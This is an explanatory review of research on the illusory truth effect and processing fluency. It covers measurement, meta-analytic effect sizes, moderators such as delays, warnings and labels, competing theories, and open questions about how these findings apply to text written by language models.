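# The illusory truth effect, processing fluency and persuasion by language models

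## What are the illusory truth effect and processing fluency?

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer because they have encountered it before. Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, understand or recall something. Psychologists most often explain the illusory truth effect in terms of fluency, arguing that repetition makes a statement feel easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. Both ideas come from laboratory work with people and short texts. Researchers now ask whether they also help to explain why text written by language models persuades people.

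Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, reported the first experiment. They gave college students 60 statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked how certain they were that each one was true or false. The statements sounded plausible, but few students were likely to know the answers. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give as examples the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false statement "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (capybaras are rodents). The students rated a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. All three lists included the same 20 statements, and the other 40 on each list appeared only once.

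On a scale from one to seven, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not change. The rise occurred for true and false statements alike. If the students had looked up the answers at home, ratings should have risen for the true statements and fallen for the false ones.

Four is the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so the average student moved from roughly "no idea" to a slight lean towards "true". The word "illusory" can mislead, because the effect does not require a false statement. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly so that nobody would leave with a false belief. The effect is illusory because repetition makes a statement seem truer, even though repetition by itself adds no evidence.

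### How researchers compute the effect

Most later experiments share a design that Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, divide into three phases. In the exposure phase people read a set of statements, and perhaps rate how interesting each one is or sort them by topic. Then comes a gap of minutes, days or weeks. In the judgment phase people rate the truth of a mixed list, half of it old and half new. The effect is a subtraction:

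effect = mean rating of repeated statements − mean rating of new statements

Suppose a reader rates eight statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). She read four of them last week and now rates them 5, 4, 4 and 5, a mean of 4.5. She rates the four new ones 4, 4, 3 and 4, a mean of 3.75. The difference between the means, 0.75 points, is her illusory truth effect. These numbers are invented, but real results can be similar. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, 51 people gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.49 and new ones 3.76 on the same scale, a difference of 0.73.

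A test with one reader and eight statements would prove very little, since the four old statements might have been more plausible to begin with. Experimenters therefore rotate which statements are old and which are new. Hassan and Barber sorted 100 statements into ten sets and built ten versions of the experiment, so that each set was used equally often as old and as new across participants. Differences in plausibility between the sets then cancel out.

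*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) catalogues 181 studies and distinguishes two measures used in the literature. The between-items measure, described above, compares ratings of old and new statements at the final test. The within-items measure subtracts a statement's rating at first exposure from its rating at the test. The 1977 experiment allows both. If people rate all statements higher in later sessions, the within-items measure will wrongly include that increase in the effect of repetition. Including new statements in each session provides a check for this drift, and in 1977 their ratings did not change.

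In their catalogue, Henderson and colleagues also distinguish verbatim repetition, where people see a claim again in the same words, from gist repetition, where they see the same meaning in different words. For example, someone might read "The zipper was invented in Norway" and later "Norwegians came up with the zipper." Psychologists have mostly studied short trivia statements. Gist repetition may be more common outside the laboratory, especially where software can easily reword a claim.

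A single person's difference score is noisy, even when the group average is solid. Zajdler and Schnuerch put this into a formula. Let γ be the real spread between people in how strongly repetition affects them, divided by the random wobble in a single rating, and let L be the number of statements each person rates in each condition. The reliability of the individual scores (how well they would correlate if the same people took the test twice) is then

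$$\rho = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + 2/L}$$

With γ at 0.5, ten old and ten new statements give a reliability of about 0.56, and forty of each give about 0.83. Recruiting more people does not raise the reliability. It only narrows the error bars around a correlation that noise has already pulled towards zero. A study therefore needs many statements to support a claim that some type of person is immune to repetition, but it can support a claim about the average effect with fewer.

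### Hedges' g and percentage points

A half-point difference is more meaningful on a six-point scale than on a hundred-point slider, so researchers often convert differences into standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small downward correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. Cohen's d is the same measure without the correction. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the usual estimate for the illusory truth effect is about medium.

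In Hassan and Barber's data, for example, the standard deviations were 0.60 for repeated statements and 0.67 for new ones, or 0.64 pooled. Dividing the mean difference of 0.73 by the pooled figure gives about 1.15, and correcting for the sample of 51 people lowers it to about 1.13. Their paper reports a d of 1.00 for the same data because it divides by the standard deviation of each person's repeated-minus-new difference. Some papers label this version d<sub>z</sub>.

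A standardised effect size can depend more on the spread used to calculate it than on the raw difference. When planning *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) estimated that a difference of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale would give a d<sub>z</sub> of about 0.34. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2023) estimated that twice that difference, also on a seven-point scale, would give only 0.21. Both calculations are correct, but they used different earlier data with very different scatter. The raw difference is therefore useful alongside any standardised one, though many older papers report too little to recover both.

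In some experiments, participants judge only whether a statement is true or false, so the natural unit for the effect is the percentage point. If 50 per cent of readers call a new statement true and 56 per cent call a repeated one true, repetition added six percentage points. The same result is also a 12 per cent increase, which sounds twice as large. In studies of persuasion, participants often rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and the effect is reported as a shift in points on that scale. An average shift of six points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

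### Processing fluency

Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) define processing fluency as the experienced ease of ongoing mental processes, including perceiving, storing, retrieving and generating information. Because fluency is a feeling that accompanies thinking, the same page can be fluent for one reader and difficult for another.

Schwarz (2023), in *Meaning in context*, distinguishes two forms of processing fluency. Perceptual fluency is the ease of identifying the physical form of something. Strong contrast between letters and background, a clear image, a longer look and earlier exposure all increase it. Conceptual fluency is the ease of working out what something means and connecting it with what one already knows. It increases when the meaning is predictable. After "She posted the letter at the post", the word "office" takes almost no effort to understand, while "mortem" makes the reader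 stop, although both words are printed equally clearly.

A third form, retrieval fluency, is the ease of bringing something to mind. Unkelbach and Greifeneder note that people judge easily recalled instances to be likely and frequent. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, also argue that retrieving a statement from memory can by itself make it seem truer, so recalling a statement may serve as the second encounter with it.

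The results of the best-known retrieval experiments are contested, though. In a 1991 study, people who had to recall many examples of their own assertive behaviour, which is hard, rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall only a few. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) cites two failed replications, one in a large national sample and one in the first preregistered direct attempt, but also a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that still found an effect of about 0.4 after correcting for unpublished results. Those experiments concern judgments about oneself, so the failures are not direct evidence against the finding about remembered statements, but they are a reason to be less confident in the retrieval form.

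Engineers who build language software use "fluent" in a different sense. They call a text fluent if it is grammatical and natural, with each word likely to follow the ones before it. This is a property of the text, so it can be assessed without asking readers how the reading felt. A flawless paragraph of tax law is fluent in this sense, though most people find it exhausting to read. A slogan in broken grammar isn't, but people process it easily once they have heard it a hundred times. The two senses overlap because predictable meaning is one of the things that raise conceptual fluency. Separate evidence is still needed to show that well-formed machine text feels easy to read, and that this ease makes it seem true.

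Two further measures help to distinguish the steps. Objective readability is a score for how hard a text is, computed from features such as word and sentence length. Felt ease of reading is how easy readers say the text was to read. Objective readability can improve without the text feeling any easier, for instance when someone splits a difficult argument into short sentences but leaves the argument just as difficult.

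### Truth ratings, attitudes and behaviour

Perceived truth is a person's rating of how true a statement is. An attitude is how favourably the person regards something, and behaviour is what the person does. A voter who reads three times that a new tram line will carry 40,000 passengers a day may find the figure more believable, but still think the tram is a waste of money and vote against it. Most studies of repetition measure only perceived truth, not attitudes or behaviour.

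Liking is also distinct from belief. The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more, such as a face, a melody or a brand name, after repeated contact with it. People can come to like a melody more even though it cannot be true or false, so an increase in liking does not show that anyone's beliefs have changed.

A truth rating for an opinion, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", comes close to measuring an attitude. Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with 552 people on facts, falsehoods and opinions. When participants first sorted the statements by topic, repetition raised truth ratings for all three kinds. When participants had first labelled a statement as an opinion, repetition no longer raised its rating, and it lowered the ratings of general opinions (those without political content). The effect of repetition on truth ratings of opinions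 therefore seems to depend a good deal on what readers do when they first see the statement.

Hassan and Barber describe an earlier experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, and that suspicion lowered their belief in the claim. Lists of trivia, such as facts about zippers and giraffes, give readers little reason for such suspicion.

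### Language models and three questions about transfer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one word or fragment at a time. Developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare alternative answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This affects the model's content as well as its style, including tone, length, layout and directness. It may also favour text that people find easy to read, although preferring an answer doesn't measure how easy it is to read.

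Whether the psychology carries over to such text is really three questions, and evidence on one of them settles little about the others.

People probably respond to repeated or easy-to-read text from a language model as they do to such text from a person, since a reader's sense of ease depends on the words and the reader and very little on who wrote them. But readers who suspect that a machine wrote the text, or that it is part of a campaign, may discount it. Researchers could test this by showing people machine-written claims once or several times, or in easier and harder versions, and comparing the ratings with those for human text.

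A language model's answer could be easy to read and yet persuade people entirely through its arguments. To test whether repetition or ease of reading explains why such text persuades, an experimenter has to vary one of them while holding the claims and evidence constant, and then measure attitudes as well as truth ratings.

To test whether language models rate repeated claims as truer, an experimenter shows a model a claim once or several times and asks it to rate the claim's truth. As in studies of people, the experimenter then subtracts the rating for less repetition from the rating for more. A positive difference would matter wherever people use models to check facts or grade arguments. It could occur without the model feeling anything, and it would not show how people respond to what the model writes.

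## How much does repetition raise belief, and when does it fail?

On average, one earlier encounter with a statement raises its truth rating by a little over a third of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, in which Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They excluded conditions in which people had encountered a statement several times before rating it.

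A g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect. This assumes that the two ratings are independent and that both sets follow a normal curve with the same spread. With the spread that Hassan and Barber found on their six-point scale, the effect is about a quarter of a point. The 60 per cent figure is a little too high for single ratings, which would be closer to 50 per cent because they vary more than the ratings in most of these studies, where each "rating" is one person's average over many statements.

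### The correction for small studies

Journals publish significant results more readily than null results, and a small study usually reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large. A plain average of published results therefore tends to be too high. Ye and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which charts each result's size against its precision. If no results are missing, the imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides of the average and the precise ones lie close to it. In this plot, most of the imprecise results were significant and positive, with few non-significant ones to balance them. The most precise results clustered below the plain average.

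They then estimated what a perfectly precise study would find, using a method called PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error). It fits a line through the results:

$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,SE_i^2 + \varepsilon_i$$

Here g<sub>i</sub> is one result, SE<sub>i</sub> is its standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the remaining scatter. The slope β<sub>1</sub> measures how far imprecise studies overshoot. The 0.37 is the intercept β<sub>0</sub>, the predicted effect when the standard error is zero.

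The lopsided plot suggests, but doesn't prove, that some null results were never published. Small studies might show larger effects for other reasons, for instance if they used statements that were less obviously true or false. PEESE also becomes less accurate when results differ a lot between studies, as they do here. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effect varies between conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the true effects are normally distributed, roughly one in five is below zero. Some of this variation comes from conditions in which experimenters indicated that statements were false. Some may also be an artefact of dividing by standard deviations that differ between studies.

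*The truth about the truth*, the earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), gave a higher figure. It pooled 51 studies, the latest from 2006, before the field's recent growth. It estimated an effect of 0.39 on the within-items measure and about 0.50 on the between-items measure. Ye and colleagues used only the between-items measure, so their 0.37 should be compared with the 0.50. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the effect has weakened, since the newer estimate includes the correction for small studies and covers more news headlines.

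Henderson and colleagues first planned to update the 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, but they made a systematic map instead because too many papers omitted the necessary numbers. Of the 51 studies in the meta-analysis, 23 gave no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues estimated them from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues objected that studies that report standard deviations may differ from those that don't, and concluded that nobody could validly pool the whole literature.

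Ye and colleagues pooled the studies anyway, but had to fill in 136 missing standard deviations and 282 missing correlations between people's ratings of repeated and new statements. When they reran the analysis with the lowest and highest values seen in other studies, the effect size g ranged only from 0.35 to 0.44. This answers much of the objection about missing standard deviations, but it can't make up for results that researchers never reported.

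The map also gives a reason to suspect such gaps. Of 129 studies that tested for an overall effect, 124 (96 per cent) reported one, and the proportion was similar for unpublished work. Henderson and colleagues doubt that the studies had enough statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) to succeed so often. The success rate may be less suspicious than it looks, though, because comparing each person's ratings of old and new statements is an efficient design. If those two ratings correlate at 0.5 and the true effect is 0.37, a study with 89 people, the average for laboratory studies in the map, has about 93 per cent power, while a study with 40 people has about 60 per cent. Some selective reporting remains likely, since the smallest sample in the map was 12 people.

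### Headlines, paraphrases and delays

The average also comes from a narrow range of experiments. Three quarters of the studies in the map used trivia, 85 per cent showed each statement once before the test, and 82 per cent repeated it word for word. More than half tested students. The table gives subgroup averages from Ye and colleagues, who did not adjust them for other differences between the studies.

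| Condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Verbatim repetition | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Gist repetition | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Test immediately after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
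| Test within a day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Test after two days to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test after more than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |

The effect for news headlines is less than half the effect for trivia. With an effect size of 0.17, a repeated headline would be rated as more truthful than a new one about 55 per cent of the time. Experimenters usually choose trivia that few people can judge, whereas misinformation researchers use existing headlines, and readers can already tell many of the true ones from the false. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more sceptical.

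Even a small effect can appear reliably in realistic material. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018, *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*) showed people fake-news headlines that had circulated around the 2016 US presidential election, laid out as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once before made it seem more accurate, both in the same session and a week later, although people found the headlines hard to believe overall. Lyons (2023) analysed three nationally representative US surveys in which people rated political headlines and then, about two weeks later, rated a second set that included half of the originals. The effect grew with age and was strongest in people over 60, but the differences between age groups were quite small.

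Gist repetition has the larger average in the table, but that average comes from only 16 effect sizes. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between gist and verbatim repetition (p = 0.24). The data therefore give no good reason to think that a paraphrase works better than an exact copy, though they suggest that rewording leaves the effect intact if the meaning stays the same.

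The effect can reverse when a new statement resembles an earlier one but changes its meaning. Nadarevic and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found that people rated a statement as less true if they had earlier seen one with similar wording and an incompatible meaning. For example, someone who has read that a bridge opened in 1932 may well distrust a later claim that it opened in 1952.

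The averages for different delays show no steady decline, but they come from studies that used different tasks and materials. A better test varies only the delay, as Henderson and colleagues did in *The Trajectory of Truth*. They tested 567 people immediately, and after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared at all four delays but shrank as the delay grew. Little is known about longer delays, because only about 6 per cent of the test sessions in the systematic map took place more than a month after exposure.

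Repetition raises the ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts. The averages of 0.46 and 0.33 do not differ significantly after controlling for other features of the studies, and the proportion of true statements in an experiment has no detectable effect. Repetition can therefore spread accurate information as well as errors. It also somewhat influences people who know the correct answer.

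These experiments leave a gap that matters outside the laboratory, because in almost all of them the same person rates repeated and new statements side by side, which makes the familiar ones stand out. Only five effect sizes come from designs in which one group rated only repeated statements and another rated only new ones. They average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect and with one larger than the overall average.

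### What further repetitions add

Politicians and advertisers repeat their claims many times. Hassan and Barber tested the effect of more repetitions in two online experiments. In the first, 51 people saw trivia statements between one and nine times while rating how interesting the statements were. In the second, 57 people saw them up to 27 times, in a session that lasted over an hour. A week later, both groups rated the truth of old and new statements on the six-point scale.

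| Earlier exposures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of exposures adds about the same amount:

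$$\text{truth rating} \approx a + b\,\log_2(1+n)$$

Here n is the number of earlier exposures, a is the rating of a new statement and b is the gain from each doubling of n + 1. Fitting this line to the published averages gives b as about 0.24 points in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. The researchers correlated each participant's ratings with the number of exposures and with its logarithm. The logarithm fit better, with an average correlation of 0.56 in the second experiment, against 0.47 for the plain number.

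The first exposure raised belief more than twice as much as the fitted logarithmic curve predicts. After nine exposures the differences were no longer significant. A logarithm keeps rising, though more and more slowly, but a curve that levels off completely after about ten exposures would fit these averages equally well. Hassan and Barber tested the logarithm only against a straight line.

The size of these gains also calls for some caution. Each analysis included only about a third of the people who agreed to take part. The statements were plausible but obscure, which favours a large effect. Hassan and Barber suggest that boredom may have increased the effect further, because people who pay little attention to a claim seem more susceptible to its repetition.

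Earlier work, as they describe it, shows the same general pattern. Hawkins and colleagues found shrinking gains in belief over four repetitions, and DiFonzo and colleagues found them over nine. Arkes and colleagues had people judge statements in six sessions, found a clear rise only between the first and second, and concluded that later repetitions have no effect. But small gains are easy to miss when a study compares each session only with the one before.

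None of these experiments found that belief in plain statements fell after many repetitions. But repetition made readers suspicious in the microcredit interview described earlier, so further repetition may lower belief when people notice an attempt to persuade them.

### Implausible and unwelcome claims

The evidence on whether repetition raises belief in absurd claims looks contradictory. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook as evidence that it does, even for statements like "The earth is a perfect square". Ye and colleagues cite the same experiment, together with the 2018 study of fake news, as evidence that repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements.

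The shape of the rating scale can reconcile the two readings. Suppose repetition increases readers' underlying belief in every statement by the same small amount, a fifth of a standard deviation. If half of readers call a statement true when it is new, about 58 per cent will do so after repetition. If only 2 per cent believe it at first, about 3 per cent will after repetition. Most readers are so far from believing the second statement that a small increase doesn't change their answer, and an experiment of ordinary size would probably find no effect.

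Béna and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as it raised belief in conspiracy theories, but people had also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. To test whether this difference in plausibility explained the result, Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, matched 36 conspiracy statements to 36 false trivia statements that people found equally plausible. For example, they paired a claim about mind-control devices in vaccines with the false claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land.

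Among 296 American adults, one exposure raised the average rating of conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The fourfold difference shrank to less than twofold and was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.061). A secondary analysis of individual ratings found a slightly larger effect for trivia, so the two may still differ a little. The trivia statements were less believable than the ones Hassan and Barber used, and one exposure raised their ratings by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.51 and 0.62 for Hassan and Barber's. The experiments differed in other ways, including the delay, but the contrast fits the idea that repetition raises belief most when people are undecided.

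People may also reject a claim because it conflicts with their convictions. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that they look harder for flaws in such claims, which might protect them against the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Americans who accept climate science. Participants saw a mix of climate claims and weather trivia for eight seconds each, spent 15 minutes on other tasks and then rated the old claims along with new ones.

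Participants rated claims that agreed with climate science as truer overall than sceptical claims, but repetition raised their ratings of both. In the first experiment, with 47 people who accepted climate science, the average rating of sceptical claims rose from 2.88 to 3.37 on a six-point scale. In the second, with 110, it rose from 3.18 to 3.78. Ratings of claims that agreed with the science rose by 0.75 and 0.86 points respectively. Among the 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about climate change, repeated sceptical claims averaged 3.50 and new ones 2.97. The researchers calculate a 61 per cent chance that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated sceptical claim from this group is higher than one of a new sceptical claim.

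A rating of 3.50 is the midpoint of the scale, so one exposure moved the most worried participants from mild disbelief to indecision. The result shows that conviction does not block the effect, but it is weaker evidence that conviction makes no difference, which is how Jiang and colleagues tend to read it. In both experiments the rise was smaller for the sceptical claims. The difference was not significant, but in the first experiment its confidence interval reached 0.67 points, more than the whole effect on sceptical claims. In the second experiment, each participant rated only four sceptical claims, two of them repeated. The introduction had also described the claims as trivia, which may have made readers less wary, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a more confrontational presentation might weaken the effect.

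### Judging truth at the first encounter

The size of the effect depends more on what people do when they first encounter a statement than on most features of the later test. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect was 0.47 when people only read or listened to the statement and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. When they judged whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.23.

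Direct experiments support this comparison. In two experiments with 575 people, Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had some participants first rate how interesting news headlines were and others how truthful they were. Repetition later raised perceived accuracy only in the group that had rated interest. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, report similar protection, which according to Hassan and Barber depended on whether people knew enough to check the statements.

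One explanation is that judging truth makes people consult what they know, so they rely less on familiarity later. In their map, Henderson and colleagues raise the less encouraging possibility that people may just be trying to repeat their first answer. In that case, repetition would still change their belief, but the second rating wouldn't show it. The protection remains when researchers control for whether people remember the statements, so a desire for consistency probably doesn't fully explain it.

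The protection people get from rating a statement's truth when they first see it also seems to wear off. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that it fades after about two days, which would explain why the 1977 experiment still found an effect of repetition with two weeks between its truth ratings.

### Labels, feedback and warnings

Experimenters can also indicate during the first exposure whether a statement is true or false, which Ye and colleagues call a veracity cue. With no cue, the average effect of repetition was 0.43. With a cue that the statement was true, it was 0.70, though the advantage over no cue disappeared under some assumptions about missing data. With a cue that the statement was false, it was −0.18, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. This reversal makes sense if people remember the cue along with the statement. The average comes from 40 effect sizes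 and does not adjust for other differences between the studies, so it is less reliable as a prediction for a new experiment than as a summary of past ones.

In an exploratory analysis by type of cue, Ye and colleagues report −0.57 for qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that", −0.73 for cues about the source, −0.91 for immediate feedback, −1.12 for delayed feedback, and 0.04 for labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute a claim. These numbers seem to be changes relative to statements without a cue, because their average is close to the adjusted difference of −0.66 between false cues and no cue, and far from the −0.18 for false cues overall. If so, labels barely changed the effect of repetition.

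That conclusion rests on five effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.38, so labels might remove most of the usual effect or nearly double it. The category also mixes vague labels with explicit ones. Pennycook and colleagues marked headlines as contested by fact-checkers, which leaves open that the claims are true, and repetition still made the headlines seem more accurate. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitchell, Dodson and Schacter in which an explicit "false" label eliminated the effect. Ye and colleagues also excluded studies that showed a truth cue during the final rating, so their analysis provides little evidence about labels that are still visible when readers judge a claim.

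The large figure for source cues also needs careful interpretation. In some of those experiments, the source was enough to tell whether a statement was true, which is rarely the case outside the lab. For instance, every statement in a female voice was false. Nadarevic and colleagues compared experts and reliable news outlets with laypeople and dubious outlets. People believed the credible sources more, but previous exposure raised perceived truth regardless of the source.

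General warnings that some statements will be false, but that don't identify which ones, made no significant difference in the pooled data. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one. With a warning before the test, it was 0.38, compared with 0.37 without one. However, Ye and colleagues cite experiments by Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman in which a warning before the first exposure reduced the effect but a warning before the test did not.

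The pooled analysis could have missed a real benefit of warnings for several reasons. Many papers don't report whether participants were warned, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate this for 162 of the 366 effect sizes at first exposure and for 259 at the test. They grouped stronger warnings with the routine instruction that half the statements were false. They also left out studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, which are the most likely to include a forceful warning. Asking people to judge each statement's truth already puts them on alert, so a warning may add little.

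Experiments that randomly assign people to receive a warning or not suggest that an early warning can weaken the illusory truth effect. They are better evidence than comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. A warning still leaves readers to work out which statements are false, whereas a clear correction of a particular claim gives them something specific to remember when they see the claim again.

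## Why does a repeated claim seem truer?

The most common explanation is that people take ease of understanding as a sign of truth. When someone reads "The zipper was invented in Norway" for the second time, memory traces from the first reading make the sentence easier to understand. The reader feels this ease but doesn't necessarily know its cause. In everyday life, statements that feel easy have more often been true than false, partly because people hear true claims more often than any particular false one. The reader therefore rates the statement as truer.

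On this account, repetition affects belief only by making a sentence feel easy to read, and that feeling affects belief only because of how the reader interprets it. A reader who knows that a sentence feels easy because she saw it ten minutes ago could discount the feeling. It should also be possible to teach people that ease means something other than truth, and the best-known test of the account tries to do this.

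### Training people to link ease with falsehood

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) argued that people learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth, much as they learn to use haze to judge how far away hills are. His first experiment varied how easy statements were to process without repeating them, and again found that people judged the easier statements truer.

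In the second experiment, participants judged simple statements, such as "Sunlight contains ultraviolet radiation" and "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each answer whether they were right. True statements always appeared in pale colours that were hard to read against the background, and false ones in stronger colours that were easy to read. Participants then judged obscure statements, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah", without feedback. They called the pale statements true more often than the easy-to-read ones, which reversed the usual effect.

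The third experiment used the same kind of colour training but then tested repetition. People who had learned to link legibility with falsehood judged new statements truer than repeated ones, although repetition was not part of their training. This suggests that legible print and repetition produce a similar feeling, and that people interpret it by the same rule. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes processing easier, but that people do not interpret this ease automatically.

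Later work suggests that fluency may not be a single feeling with a single meaning. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva and colleagues (2016) tried to reverse the effect of repetition by training people on repetition. One group of students learned from feedback that repeated statements were false and new ones true, while another group had the colour training. The colour group reversed its judgments of obscure statements, as in Unkelbach's experiment, but the repetition group still tended to call repeated statements true.

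In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues gave 53 students colour training, linking legibility with truth for some and with falsehood for others. The students then judged statements that varied in both legibility and repetition. Those who had learned to link legibility with falsehood applied that rule to the colours but still judged repeated statements truer than new ones. Repetition influenced them more than it influenced the students who had learned to link legibility with truth. The transfer that Unkelbach found may therefore depend on a test in which only repetition varies and people have nothing else to apply their new rule to.

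Both experiments were small, but they suggest that the effect of easy processing depends on what makes it easy. Silva and colleagues propose that people link repetition to truth more strongly because that link is more often valid in everyday life. Repetition also makes both the wording and the meaning of a statement easier to process, and meaning is more relevant to whether the statement is true.

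Easy processing also tends to feel pleasant, so people might believe repeated statements because repetition slightly improves their mood. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) tested this and found that positive feelings did not influence the effect of repetition.

### Recognition and familiarity

People might also believe a repeated statement because they remember it. In the recognition account, a reader remembers seeing the claim before and treats that earlier encounter as support. In the familiarity account, she has only a vague sense of having seen it and assumes it came from a lesson or a newspaper, when it came from the first part of the experiment. *Truth by Repetition* (Unkelbach et al., 2019) also lists frequency as an explanation, in which people treat how often they have seen a claim as evidence for it.

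Familiarity and fluency are hard to separate, since many psychologists think a statement feels familiar because it is easy to process. In Unkelbach's learning account, people can take that ease directly as a sign of truth, whereas in the familiarity account they first mistake it for a memory and then trust the memory.

Silva and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity plays a role. At the end of their second experiment, they asked the students which statements had appeared in its first part. The students had judged 65 per cent of the statements they thought were old to be true, compared with 46 per cent of those they thought were new, whether or not they remembered correctly. The colour training did not significantly change this pattern. But these are correlations, and a statement may seem familiar because someone already believes it. The students also remembered the old statements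 well, so they may have followed a rule of trusting what they recognised, without using any feeling of ease. Silva and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out.

Conscious recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because repetition also raises belief when people don't remember where they came across a statement. Unkelbach and Stahl's model includes both recollection, which people control, and ease of processing, which arises automatically. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes an "illusion of knowledge" effect, in which people repeatedly exposed to information wrongly remember having known it before the experiment. This also fits the familiarity account, since people have little reason to discount a claim that seems to come from their own general knowledge.

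### Coherent links in memory

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, explain the effect through the contents of memory rather than a feeling. They propose that people judge a statement truer when it has more "references" in memory, meaning stored concepts that correspond to its parts, and when these fit together. Reading that the zipper was invented in Norway activates "zipper", "invention" and "Norway" and links them. On the second reading, the statement matches those links, so it seems true.

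The accounts make the same prediction when a statement is repeated word for word, but they differ when it is reworded with the same meaning, as in "Norwegians came up with the zipper". Recognising the printed words more easily should help little here, since most of them are different. The referential account predicts a clear effect because the links between the concepts are the same. So does a version of the fluency account that includes ease of understanding the meaning. The finding that repeating the gist also raises belief therefore counts against an explanation based only on familiar wording, but it doesn't distinguish between conceptual fluency and coherent references.

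Contradictory statements distinguish the fluency and referential accounts more clearly. Suppose someone who has read that the zipper comes from Norway then reads "The zipper was invented in Denmark". A simple fluency account predicts a higher truth rating, because nearly all the words are familiar and the sentence should be easy to read. The referential account predicts no increase, because the link to Denmark conflicts with the stored link to Norway. Ye and colleagues cite an argument by Udry and Barber that shared concepts don't produce the effect when the two statements connect them inconsistently. In the experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues described earlier, reading a conflicting statement first even made people rate the new one as less true.

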